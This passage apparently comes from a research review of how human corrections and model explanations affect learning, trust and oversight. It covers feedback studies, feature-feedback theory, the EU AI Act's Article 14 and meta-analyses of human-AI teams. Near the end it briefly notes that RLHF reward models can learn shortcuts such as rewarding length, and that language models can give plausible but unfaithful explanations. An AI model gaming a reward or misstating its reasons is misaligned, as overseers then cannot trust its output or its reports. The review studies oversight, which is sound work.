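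Of the 15 studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni surveyed, ten used feedback from people and four used feedback from a program. The remaining paper has no information about the source. The survey covers only text models. Simulation seems to be more common in work on images, where Ross and colleagues, Dembinsky and colleagues, and Delzer and Bender all used a program to supply the corrections. Lee and colleagues' yes-or-no study is unusual in using crowd workers.

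Simulated annotators can be quite artificial. For a text experiment, Teso and Kersting used an automatic procedure to mark 20% of the words as relevant, and the simulated annotator judged every explanation by that list, which a person would not have.

Corrections from real people can still improve a model. In a 2016 experiment described by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers LIME explanations for ten predictions of a text classifier. The workers marked words that should not have mattered, and the researchers removed those words from the training data and retrained the model. The model generalised better after each of three rounds.

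Crossing out a word is an easy kind of correction, though. According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, lay people are not good at adjusting weights, and they mostly comment on the few features that surprise them, as they did in the income experiment. Corrections that each improve one prediction can also make the model worse when combined.

### Early successes and early mistakes

People's judgements can depend on the order in which they see things, which psychologists call an order effect. This would be a problem for correction if annotators stopped checking a model after first seeing it succeed, or rejected its good explanations after first seeing it fail.

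*Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) found signs that people who saw correct outputs early understood the model better but relied on it too much, while those who saw mistakes early underestimated it. The first group also made significantly more errors, according to *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies. However, Pesenti and colleagues point out that the participants chose which cases to inspect and could not correct the outputs.

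Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, let people make corrections. They showed 153 crowd workers three rounds of 30 images with boxes around human faces, supposedly drawn by a program but actually drawn by the researchers. Everyone saw 18 errors in total, but accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. People noticed these changes, but the changes didn't significantly affect how much they trusted the program at the end.

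Trust ratings contain little information about the corrections people give, so Pesenti and colleagues measured the corrections themselves in two experiments with 713 people. Each heavily blurred photograph contained one face and a box, which served as the explanation and showed where a classifier had supposedly found the face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The box fitted the face exactly in 60% of the images, overlapped it by a quarter in some, and missed it in the rest.

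In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 images in one session. They were split into three groups. The share of the model's boxes that were correct rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for the third. People's final boxes covered 75–76% of the face on average in all three groups. The order effect was clearest on difficult images with a misplaced box, where the final boxes of people who had seen most of the errors early overlapped the model's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups. Early errors made people slightly less willing to follow the model, which helped here because the model was wrong.

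In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the model had been updated in between. Only the first session differed between groups. In the second, people covered 78% of the face on average, whatever they had seen before. Accuracy on misplaced boxes differed slightly, at 68% for people who had first seen a poor model and 70% for those who had first seen a good one. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear of an update.

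Trust ratings did not differ by order in either experiment. Both samples were large enough to detect small to medium effects, so these results are good evidence that order matters little in this kind of task. They don't refute Nourani and colleagues, whose participants did a different task.

### Did the corrections improve the boxes?

Pesenti and colleagues call the quality of the corrections generally satisfactory. But a useful correction must also improve on what it replaces, which their design lets us check. The table compares the average overlap with the face before and after people's corrections. The first column of numbers follows from how many boxes of each kind people saw.

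| Images | Model's boxes | People's final boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, easy | 65% | 88% |
| Experiment 1, difficult | 65% | 62% |
| Experiment 2, second session, easy | 68% | 89% |
| Experiment 2, second session, difficult | 68% | 66% |

On easy images, people improved the boxes a lot. On difficult images, people made the boxes slightly worse on average, because the damage to good boxes outweighed the repairs to bad ones. In the first experiment, when the box on a difficult image already fitted exactly, people's final box overlapped it by only 67%.

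The instructions encouraged this by asking people to move any box they could improve "even slightly", and six seconds is not long to study a blurred photograph. A model might also learn from imprecise boxes. Lee and colleagues got better results from one-word answers than from exact outlines. This experiment did not test that possibility, because the classifier did not exist and the corrections never trained anything. Still, active learning tends to select difficult cases, where corrections may do more harm than good.

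The task also made good corrections easier to give, because everyone knows what a face looks like and participants only had to find it. Even a biologist can be unsure what counts as evidence that a leaf is infected.

### Does correcting a model lower trust in it?

In their 2020 experiment, Honeycutt and colleagues asked about half of the participants only to judge whether the program got each image right or wrong. The others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and they believed that the program learned from this between rounds. They trusted the program less than the first group did and thought it less accurate, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. The effects were small, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust and 3.5% of the variation in the accuracy estimates. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that people remember errors better when they have to spend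 time fixing them.

The two groups differed in whether they made corrections and whether they thought the program was learning. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) added the two missing combinations and analysed 107 people, some from the original experiment. Believing the program was learning made no significant difference. People who made corrections thought the program had changed more for the worse, but their accuracy estimates were not significantly lower (p = 0.050), and neither was their trust. The abstract nevertheless lists lower trust as a finding. The experiment had fewer people than the 2020 one and could easily have missed a small effect, but it does not confirm the earlier result.

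In two further experiments, with 144 crowd workers and 94 students, participants reviewed a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. It highlighted the five words that contributed most to each decision. Some participants only reviewed the results, some also believed that the program learned from their labels and ratings, and some could replace the highlighted words as well. Correcting the explanations had no significant effect on trust or the accuracy estimates.

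Honeycutt and colleagues think the reason is that a face is either in a place or not, whereas people can reasonably disagree about which five words matter most. So changing the words may feel less like correcting a mistake. This is possible, but the tasks also differed in length and material, and everyone in the text experiments saw explanations.

More troublingly, people misjudged whether the program was improving. Its accuracy was 80% in every round of all three experiments, but people who reviewed faces thought it was getting worse, and people who reviewed text thought it was getting better, even when they had no reason to think it was learning. An annotator's impression that a model is improving is therefore weak evidence that it is.

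People who trust a model less may still correct it just as well. In the 2020 experiment, only 4 of 157 people failed a check that required them to recognise at least 75% of the program's errors and 75% of its correct results. Distrust may matter more if it makes people stop using the model or giving feedback.

### Explaining a model that people cannot fix

Smith-Renner and colleagues (2020) reached a different conclusion about trust in an experiment that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni summarise. Crowd workers saw explanations from text classifiers of varying quality. Explanations of poor models lowered trust and increased frustration, but being able to give feedback counteracted both effects. Workers were most frustrated when they saw explanations but could not respond. Some who could only confirm or correct labels described their feedback as inadequate.

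This is a good practical reason to let people correct a model when showing them its explanations. Whether it also improves oversight depends on how the corrections change the model. If people regain trust in a poor model just because they can give feedback, they lose a useful warning. In this experiment, the program raised or lowered a word's weight by 20% in response to feedback, so people may have had some reason to trust it more. But some participants expected the model to improve after the session even if they had given no feedback.

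Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni call the evidence on feedback and trust inconclusive. They suggest that developers or experts on the team should make the corrections where possible, since a loss of trust matters more among a system's end users.

### Telling people what a robot has not learned

People can also learn from an explanation which corrections the model needs. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested this with a robot arm that learned to carry a mug of coffee across a table. People guided the arm by hand to teach it to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from a laptop and from people.

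A demonstration can leave a goal unclear. If the mug passes the laptop at a different distance each time, the person may not care about the laptop or may have been concentrating on the mug. Merker and colleagues describe this with a formula for the probability that a person demonstrates the path τ:

P(τ) ∝ exp( Σ βᵢ · θᵢ · φᵢ(τ) )

Here φᵢ(τ) measures a feature of the path, such as its distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how carefully they attended to it. If βᵢ is zero, the term disappears whatever the value of θᵢ, so the demonstration contains no information about how much the person cares about the feature.

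Twelve people took part, and each taught the robot under three conditions:

- In the unguided condition, the robot only asked for demonstrations.
- In the rollout condition, it first carried the mug in the way it had learned, so that people could see what was wrong.
- In the explanation condition, it named the feature it was uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop.

The explanation always named the right feature. In practice, the robot would have to identify that feature itself, for instance by looking for features that vary widely between demonstrations, and it could pick the wrong one.

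Merker and colleagues then trained the robot on the new demonstrations and a fixed set of earlier ones. They measured how well the paths it now preferred met the four goals, using a scale based on the range between the worst and best available paths. The score rose by 0.021 with explanations but fell by 0.018 in the unguided condition and by 0.016 after a rollout.

However, the program also treated the demonstrations differently after an explanation. It assumed that the person had attended to the named feature and neglected the others, and it set the values of β accordingly. When it treated all demonstrations alike, the score fell by 0.017 with explanations too. When it made the same assumption for all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Most of the measured benefit therefore came from how the program interpreted the demonstrations. Merker and colleagues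 argue that this interpretation is justified only when the robot has told people what to focus on, so the explanation is still useful. But the experiment does not show that explanations made the demonstrations themselves much better.

Explanations changed the corrections people gave. People mostly reported focusing on the feature the explanation named, whereas after watching a rollout they often misjudged what the robot had failed to learn. With explanations, the other features varied more, up to 3.4 times as much as in the unguided condition. A program that doesn't account for this could wrongly infer that a person doesn't mind spilling coffee, when they were only neglecting the mug's angle temporarily.

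The named feature hardly improved on average, because people understood the request in opposite ways. When told that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people kept the mug as far away as possible, while others demonstrated a safe working distance and brought it closer than they had without guidance. A simulated annotator would not have revealed this problem. Explanations did not significantly reduce workload. Five people preferred explanations, five preferred rollouts, and two preferred no guidance.

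### Naming the feature that separates two cases

A more restrictive question leaves less room for misunderstanding. In discriminative feature feedback, a formal model of learning that Dasgupta and colleagues introduced in 2018, the teacher only has to name a difference between two cases. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, describe each round as follows:

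1. A new case arrives.
2. The program predicts its label and shows an earlier case with that label as its explanation.
3. If the prediction is right, the teacher does nothing.
4. If it is wrong, the teacher gives the right label and names a feature that the new case has and the earlier one lacks.

Suppose the program labels a dolphin a fish because it has seen a halibut. The teacher answers that a dolphin is a mammal and, unlike the halibut, has no gills. The program then limits its halibut rule to animals with gills. If it next labels a tadpole a fish, the teacher might point out that a tadpole has no scales, and the rule would then require both gills and scales.

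The theory assumes that all cases fall into m groups, that each group has a single label, and that one feature can separate any two groups with different labels. The halibut's rule then needs at most m − 1 conditions, one for each other group. With one rule per group, a program that follows this method makes at most m(m − 1) mistakes, or 90 if there are ten groups. This limit doesn't depend on the number of features, which is useful when the features could be any properties a person can name. Dasgupta and Sabato also proved that any method's worst-case number of mistakes must grow with the square of m.

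Feature feedback can give a much stronger guarantee on the number of mistakes than labels alone can. In *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025) give an example where each case has an endless list of yes-or-no properties, one of which determines the label. In the worst case, a program that is given only the labels keeps making mistakes forever. With feature feedback, it makes at most one, because the teacher responds to the first mistake by naming that property.

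### What a teacher's mistake costs

All of this assumes that the teacher never makes mistakes. Suppose the teacher says that the dolphin differs from the halibut because the dolphin is grey. This is true of these two animals but not of mammals and fish in general, and the halibut's rule will now exclude every grey fish. The program cannot detect the mistake at once, because colour does separate the two animals. Unusual cases such as the platypus can cause the same problem even if the teacher is careful.

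Dasgupta and Sabato's program guards against such errors by waiting until it has heard the same feature several times before changing a rule. Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, found a simpler method with a better guarantee. The program changes the rule immediately but deletes any rule that reaches m conditions, since a sound rule never needs that many. If the teacher's feedback is faulty in k rounds, the program makes at most

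m(m − 1) + mk

mistakes. The table shows the largest possible number of mistakes with ten groups, assuming for the 2020 method that all the errors could be alike:

| Faulty rounds | Waiting for repetition (2020) | Deleting long rules (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 90 |
| 5 | 915 | 140 |
| 20 | 6,330 | 290 |

Even with the better method, one wrong answer from the teacher can cause up to ten wrong predictions. Without the assumption about groups, it can cause more. Bar Oz and colleagues consider any problem that a program can learn from a perfect teacher while making at most d mistakes. A program that starts again whenever it exceeds d mistakes makes at most (k + 1)d + k mistakes when k rounds are faulty. If d is 90 and 20 rounds are faulty, the limit is 1,910 mistakes. They also proved that for some problems no method can do much better.

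A wrong reason can cause more mistakes than a wrong label because the program may reuse it. When the best methods learn from labels alone, each additional wrong label adds only about one mistake as the number of wrong labels grows. In Bar Oz and colleagues' hardest example, the program keeps showing a mislabelled case as its explanation, and the features that the teacher names in reply contain no useful information. The program detects this only after making d mistakes.

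These are worst cases, in which the errors come at the most damaging moments. The results are better if cases arrive at random and a fixed share of them are exceptions. With ten groups and 1% exceptions, the 2020 guarantee allows the program to be wrong all the time, whereas the error rate of a second method by Sabato approaches 1% as the number of cases grows. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether real teachers are closer to the random case or the worst case. If they repeat the same mistake, such as naming colour whenever two animals differ in colour, exceptions may not be rare.

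## Do explanations help people catch wrong decisions?

The people who oversee a deployed model usually can't retrain it. They have to accept or overrule its outputs one at a time, and an explanation is supposed to help them notice when an output is wrong. The European Union is making this kind of oversight a legal requirement for some AI systems, so it matters whether people can do it.

### What the law asks for

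Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems while they are in use, for example software that ranks job applicants. Under the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply such a system in a way that enables its overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware that people may rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
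- interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available;
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it;
- stop it safely.

Article 14 does not itself require an explanation for every decision or set a share of errors that overseers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that other articles deal with accuracy, data quality and transparency, and that oversight is meant for the risks that remain.

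These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to the law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing now gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared.

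Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, set out what an overseer needs in practice. They treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer collects cues until there is enough evidence to step in. They name three conditions for monitoring and two for intervening. The table applies them to a radiologist who checks a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans:

| Condition | How it could fail |
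|---|---|
| The information is available | The program does not show that it was unsure |
| The overseer detects it | The warning is in a corner of a crowded screen |
| The overseer interprets it correctly | The radiologist takes a highlighted shadow for a bleed |
| The overseer is able to act | Only a senior colleague may change the report |
| The intervention is feasible | There is no time for a second look |

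An explanation can help with the first three conditions but not the last two. Gaube and colleagues list the limited effectiveness of explanations among the obstacles to oversight, along with long stretches of passive watching and productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. They also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

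In four workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check how a language model had graded 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the model was weak and check there, and they wanted more insight into its abilities and decisions to help them do this.

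### When a review does more good than harm

People who overrule a model correct some of its mistakes and spoil some of its right answers. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and is right with probability a. An overseer overturns a share h of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. With two options, overturning a wrong answer always makes it right, and overturning a right one always makes it wrong. After the review, the share of right answers is

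a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

This is higher than a only if (1 − a)h is greater than a · f, or

h / f > a / (1 − a)

At 80% accuracy, the overseer therefore has to be more than 4 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. At 95% accuracy, the ratio has to be more than 19. The table follows one overseer, who overturns 60% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones (a ratio of 12), through 2,000 cases from each of four models:

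| Model accuracy | Ratio needed | Mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 240 | 80 | +160 |
| 90% | 9 | 120 | 90 | +30 |
| 95% | 19 | 60 | 95 | −35 |
| 99% | 99 | 12 | 99 | −87 |

This person is good at the job but still makes the two best models worse. An explanation would have to raise the ratio to help with those models.

The condition changes if some mistakes matter more than others. If each of the model's mistakes does ten times as much harm as a mistake the overseer introduces, the ratio needed at 95% accuracy falls from 19 to 1.9. The condition is harder to meet when there are more than two options, because an overseer may replace one wrong answer with another, and h then includes only the mistakes the overseer changes to the right answer.

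The choice of cases to review also matters. On the near-even cases that uncertainty sampling picks, the ratio needed is close to 1 if the model's probabilities are accurate, so almost any knowledge of the subject is enough. A review can easily spoil confident predictions, but these also include mistakes that nobody queries.

Most experiments on explanations report overall accuracy, which does not measure how many errors people catch. For example, if a model is 80% accurate and people overturn 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, final accuracy is 84%. If an explanation makes people more willing to accept the model's answers, they might overturn 50% of the wrong ones and 4% of the right ones. Final accuracy would then rise to 86.8%, even though people would catch fewer errors.

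### What the pooled experiments found

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people made decisions that were either right or wrong. AI advice with an explanation improved their performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help. Almost all of this improvement came from the advice. Explanations added 0.09 standard deviations compared with advice alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), in an analysis of 7,706 participants. If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is about 12 percentage points, the gain from explanations is about one point.

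Even this may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance whether it had assigned people to groups at random and whether it had excluded participants afterwards:

| Risk of bias | Added by explanations (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

Feature attributions added 0.11 and examples 0.07, while counterfactuals subtracted 0.02, but the differences between these types could easily be due to chance. Haag left out experiments in which each person worked under several conditions and experiments that showed explanations only after the decision. The results therefore cover explanations only as an immediate aid, and people may still learn from them over time.

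Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, compared people working with AI against people alone and, as a stricter test, against whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Across 106 experiments from 74 papers, the combination was better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but worse than the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations. Including the AI's explanations made no significant difference to either result.

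What did matter was who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier experiment, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
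| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying bird pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was 73% accurate on the bird pictures, so the ratio needed to break even is 2.7. People raised accuracy by 17 points, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. On the hotel reviews, they fell short of the break-even ratio. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject better than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it. If so, people would be worst at overruling a model when it is better than they are, which would make very accurate models hard to oversee.

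*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI, and found the same pattern. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002).

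That association is weak evidence that explanations help people catch errors. It comes from comparing experiments that also differ in their tasks and participants, and Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. An explanation that only made people follow the AI more often would also increase their gain over working alone whenever the AI was better than they were. Vaccaro and colleagues report no such association for the stricter comparison, and they checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each step.

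### Learning which answers to trust

In most of these experiments, people never found out whether they had decided correctly. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, argue that this makes the results look too pessimistic. They reviewed the 74 studies in the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 gave outcome feedback. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions, without practice.

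Berger and colleagues then estimated how far the combination was ahead of or behind the better of person and AI in the experiments with explanations:

| Experiments with explanations | Difference (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Without outcome feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With outcome feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

Experiments without explanations showed no evidence that feedback made a difference. The researchers interpret this to mean that an explanation draws attention to particular evidence, and feedback teaches people whether decisions based on that evidence tend to be right. Someone checking the wolf classifier might see that the map highlights snow and then learn that the animal was a husky. After a few such cases, the person would know to distrust "wolf" when the map highlights snow. Without feedback, the same maps might only make the classifier's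 answers look well founded.

This hypothesis is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so the ten that gave it may have had easier tasks or more motivated participants. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero. The figure of −0.31 compares the person and AI together with the better of the two alone, not with the same people working without explanations, so it does not mean that explanations made people worse. The average over all the experiments was already −0.23.

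People also need to see enough mistakes to learn from feedback. Over 30 decisions, a model with 80% accuracy makes about six mistakes, and a model with 95% accuracy makes one or two. If the mistakes have several causes, people may see each kind only once. To see ten mistakes by the better model, they would need about 200 cases. Only three of the ten studies with feedback examined how people's use of the AI changed over time, so it is unclear how quickly people learn from it.

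### An explanation contains nothing new about the case

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a result that makes the small average effect less surprising. Let X be everything the overseer can see about a case, Ŷ the model's prediction, and Z an explanation that a program computes from the model's input and prediction. R is the best average score that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. If X includes everything the model saw, then

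R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

Adding the explanation does not raise the best possible score, because a perfect reasoner who has X and Ŷ could work out Z without being shown it. By the same argument, the prediction adds nothing for a perfect reasoner who already has X.

Guo and colleagues assume a perfect reasoner who knows exactly how cases, predictions and true answers are related, including how often the model is wrong about huskies in snow. A real overseer doesn't know this and may not have noticed the snow, so an explanation can still help by pointing out evidence they overlooked or showing what kind of mistake the model tends to make. It cannot add facts about the animal that were not in the photograph.

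The proof also suggests estimating, before running an experiment, how much better a perfect reasoner would do with the case information than without it. If the difference is small, no explanation can help much. Guo and colleagues made this estimate for an example in which a doctor uses chest X-rays and hospital records to decide whether to order a biopsy. Using the information raised the best possible score by about 25%, so there was room for improvement. But the explanations on their own contained far less useful information than the records and images, especially those from LIME and SHAP, another attribution method. A doctor who read only the explanation would lose most of the available benefit.

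### Many people do not read them

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found by accident that people pay little attention to explanations. They asked online participants to predict whether university students would drop out, based on grades, family background and other data. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. One group saw the suggestion without an explanation, while the other groups also saw highlighted data, a bar chart or a text explaining it.

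To catch inattentive participants, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations, telling the reader to pick the wrong answer. Of the people shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. Across the 283 people analysed, the final choice took less than five seconds in 44.8% of cases.

These people were not simply careless. Their answers improved from 65.5% to 72.3% correct after they saw the AI's suggestion, and quick decisions were at least as accurate as slow ones. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everybody's first choice. In general, people spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it agreed with them. Skipping the explanation for an answer they already believe is reasonable, but people who do so will miss the mistakes they share with the model.

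When the AI disagreed with their first choice, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if the AI was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. So they could tell its right answers from its wrong ones to some extent, but their final accuracy (72.3%) was no better than the AI's own (about 73%). Text explanations did worst among people with no experience of AI, who switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong. The text made the AI more convincing to them but didn't make its mistakes easier to see. This breakdown is only descriptive, and the groups were small.

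Asking people for a first choice also has drawbacks. The longer they had spent on that choice, the less willing they were to change it, even though the AI was often right. Spillner and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which designs that make people think for themselves, including asking for a first choice, reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked those designs less.

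### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, see skipping as partly a choice. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain from getting it right. Their experiments support this in three ways:

- When the task was harder, explanations reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the prediction.
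- When the explanation was harder to understand, people used it less and relied on the AI more.
- When people could earn a larger bonus for correct work, over-reliance fell.

People were even willing to give up money to have an AI whose explanations were easier to understand.

When annotators are paid for each correct answer, they gain less from reading explanations as the model becomes more accurate, unless the project pays extra for finding mistakes. Suppose an annotator earns 10 cents per correct answer, and careful checking would correct 60% of the model's mistakes without spoiling any right answers. If the model is right 80% of the time, the annotator earns an extra 0.20 × 0.60 × 10 = 1.2 cents per check on average. If it is right 95% of the time, the annotator earns only an extra 0.3 cents.

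This also helps explain why experiments disagree. An explanation is useful when reading it takes much less work than solving the task, and when it makes a wrong answer easy to recognise. A bar chart of the factors behind a student's predicted grades meets neither condition very well, because the reader still has to decide whether those factors justify the prediction. That is harder for people who know less about the subject, which fits the earlier finding that less knowledgeable annotators followed the model when it was wrong.

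### Fairer parole decisions?

Explanations could have benefits that average accuracy doesn't measure. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people judge different groups more equally if they see how biased the AI is. In the study, 48 people without legal expertise decided whether to grant parole to candidates whose profiles were based on real criminal records. Half of the candidates had gone on to reoffend, and the researchers gave the groups matching criminal histories. Each participant made decisions without AI advice, with AI advice, and with advice plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias, in varying order.

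| | Alone | With advice | With advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Parole denials that were right | 45% | 53% | 63% |
| Accuracy gap between Black and white candidates, in points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Usability rating, out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Overall accuracy did not change, but the denials were correct more often and the gap between the groups shrank considerably. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. The gap between men and women shrank by a similar amount, although the charts did not mention sex.

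The number of decisions could explain the smaller gaps more simply. Each person's gap counts as positive whichever group it favours, so chance alone produces one. Someone who judges 8 candidates sees four from each group, and getting three right in one group and two in the other makes a gap of 25 points. For a person who is right 60% of the time about both groups, the expected gap is about 27 points with 8 decisions, 19 with 16 and 14 with 32. The observed gaps are no larger than these. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and found no significant problem with the unequal numbers of decisions, but this calculation suggests there is one.

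The improvement in denials may have a similar cause. When half of the candidates reoffend, people who are right 60% of the time must be right about more than half of their combined denials. The 45% is an average of individual scores, and it is probably low because some people denied parole so rarely that one or two mistakes gave them a very low score. This happens more easily with 8 decisions than with 32.

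The study also says little about catching wrong advice. The advice was right exactly half of the time by design, and the charts came from a random number generator, so they contained no clue to which recommendations were wrong. From the averages for accuracy and agreement, one can work out how often people overruled the AI:

| | Wrong advice overruled (h) | Right advice overruled (f) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
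| With advice | 51% | 32% | 1.6 |
| With advice and chart | 53% | 34% | 1.6 |

People with the chart overruled slightly more of both the right and the wrong advice, and were no better at telling them apart. A ratio of 1.6 is enough when the AI is right half of the time, but it would be far too low for a model that is right 80% of the time. A fairer test would give everyone the same number of decisions in each condition and use a real model whose bias makes some of its advice wrong.

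### Using cases with known answers

Annotators usually work without known answers, so a project cannot tell how accurate the model is on new cases or whether an annotator's ratio of h to f is high enough. A practical remedy is seeding, or mixing in cases whose answers are already known, for instance because several experts agreed on them or a later test settled them.

Suppose a project mixes 500 cases with known answers into its ordinary work. The model is wrong on 100 of them and right on 400. If the annotators overturn 60 of the wrong answers and 20 of the right ones, h is 60%, f is 5% and h/f is 12. Allowing for chance, the true ratio is probably between about 8 and 19. This is enough to conclude that the annotators improve the labels when the model is 80% accurate. If the model were 95% accurate, they would probably make the labels worse.

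With the better model, a random sample would need 2,000 known cases to include 100 mistakes, so a project may want to include some seeds on which the model is known to be wrong. This makes sense for measuring h and f, but annotators who get feedback on these seeds will see the model fail on one in five and may trust it too little. It would be better to give feedback on randomly selected cases, which have the usual share of mistakes, and keep the hand-picked ones for measurement. The project could also use the random cases to estimate the model's accuracy, provided that they do not come only from the uncertain cases that active learning selects.

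Seeds should test whether annotators make the right decision, rather than whether they read the explanation. Spillner and colleagues' hidden instruction effectively served as a seeded check, but most people who failed it still did the task properly. The seeds also have to resemble ordinary work. Cases on which experts agree tend to be easy, so annotators may catch more mistakes among the seeds than elsewhere. If the experts all make the same mistake, feedback based on their answers will teach it to the annotators.

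A project with seeds could also run the experiment missing from the 74 studies. It could show the answers to a random half of its annotators, show explanations to a random half of each group, and then compare h and f on seeds for which nobody gets feedback. Berger and colleagues call for studies that vary feedback in this way.

If the ratio is too low, a project can keep checking but treat each objection as a request for a second opinion. In the earlier example with 95% accuracy, the overseer corrected 60 mistakes and spoiled 95 right answers. Suppose an expert reviews those 155 cases and decides 80% of each kind correctly. The expert would keep 48 of the corrections and let through 19 of the new mistakes, turning a net loss of 35 into a gain of 29. Article 14 has a comparable rule for remote biometric identification. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two competent people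 have separately confirmed it. A second opinion helps less if the same explanation misleads both people, so the expert should decide before seeing the explanation.

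## What carries over to large language models?

Developers first train a large language model to continue text and then to imitate example answers. In the last stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers to the same request, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Comparing answers is harder than confirming a label such as "wolf", because an answer can run to several pages and be right in some places and wrong in others, but the annotator still makes a single choice for each pair.

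In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe how the choices enter training. A separate program, called the reward model, learns to give each answer a score. If d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P = eᵈ / (1 + eᵈ)

This is the formula from the income example. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 0.73. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training increases

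average score − β · (distance from the starting model)

where β sets how far the language model may drift.

Annotators therefore influence the language model only through the reward model, which can learn shortcuts of its own. If the better answers in its training data were usually longer, it may reward length rather than quality. The annotators don't see its scores or the reasons for them.

Explanations of language models are often text written by a model. Text can name a property, such as "answers the question before giving background", that highlighted words would not show. But a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any decision, so it is hard to know whether an explanation is faithful.

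### Dividing the work by confidence

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind tested how an AI assistant can help annotators check facts. Skilled annotators labeled 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model, as accurate or inaccurate. Crowd workers then judged the same sentences using web searches.

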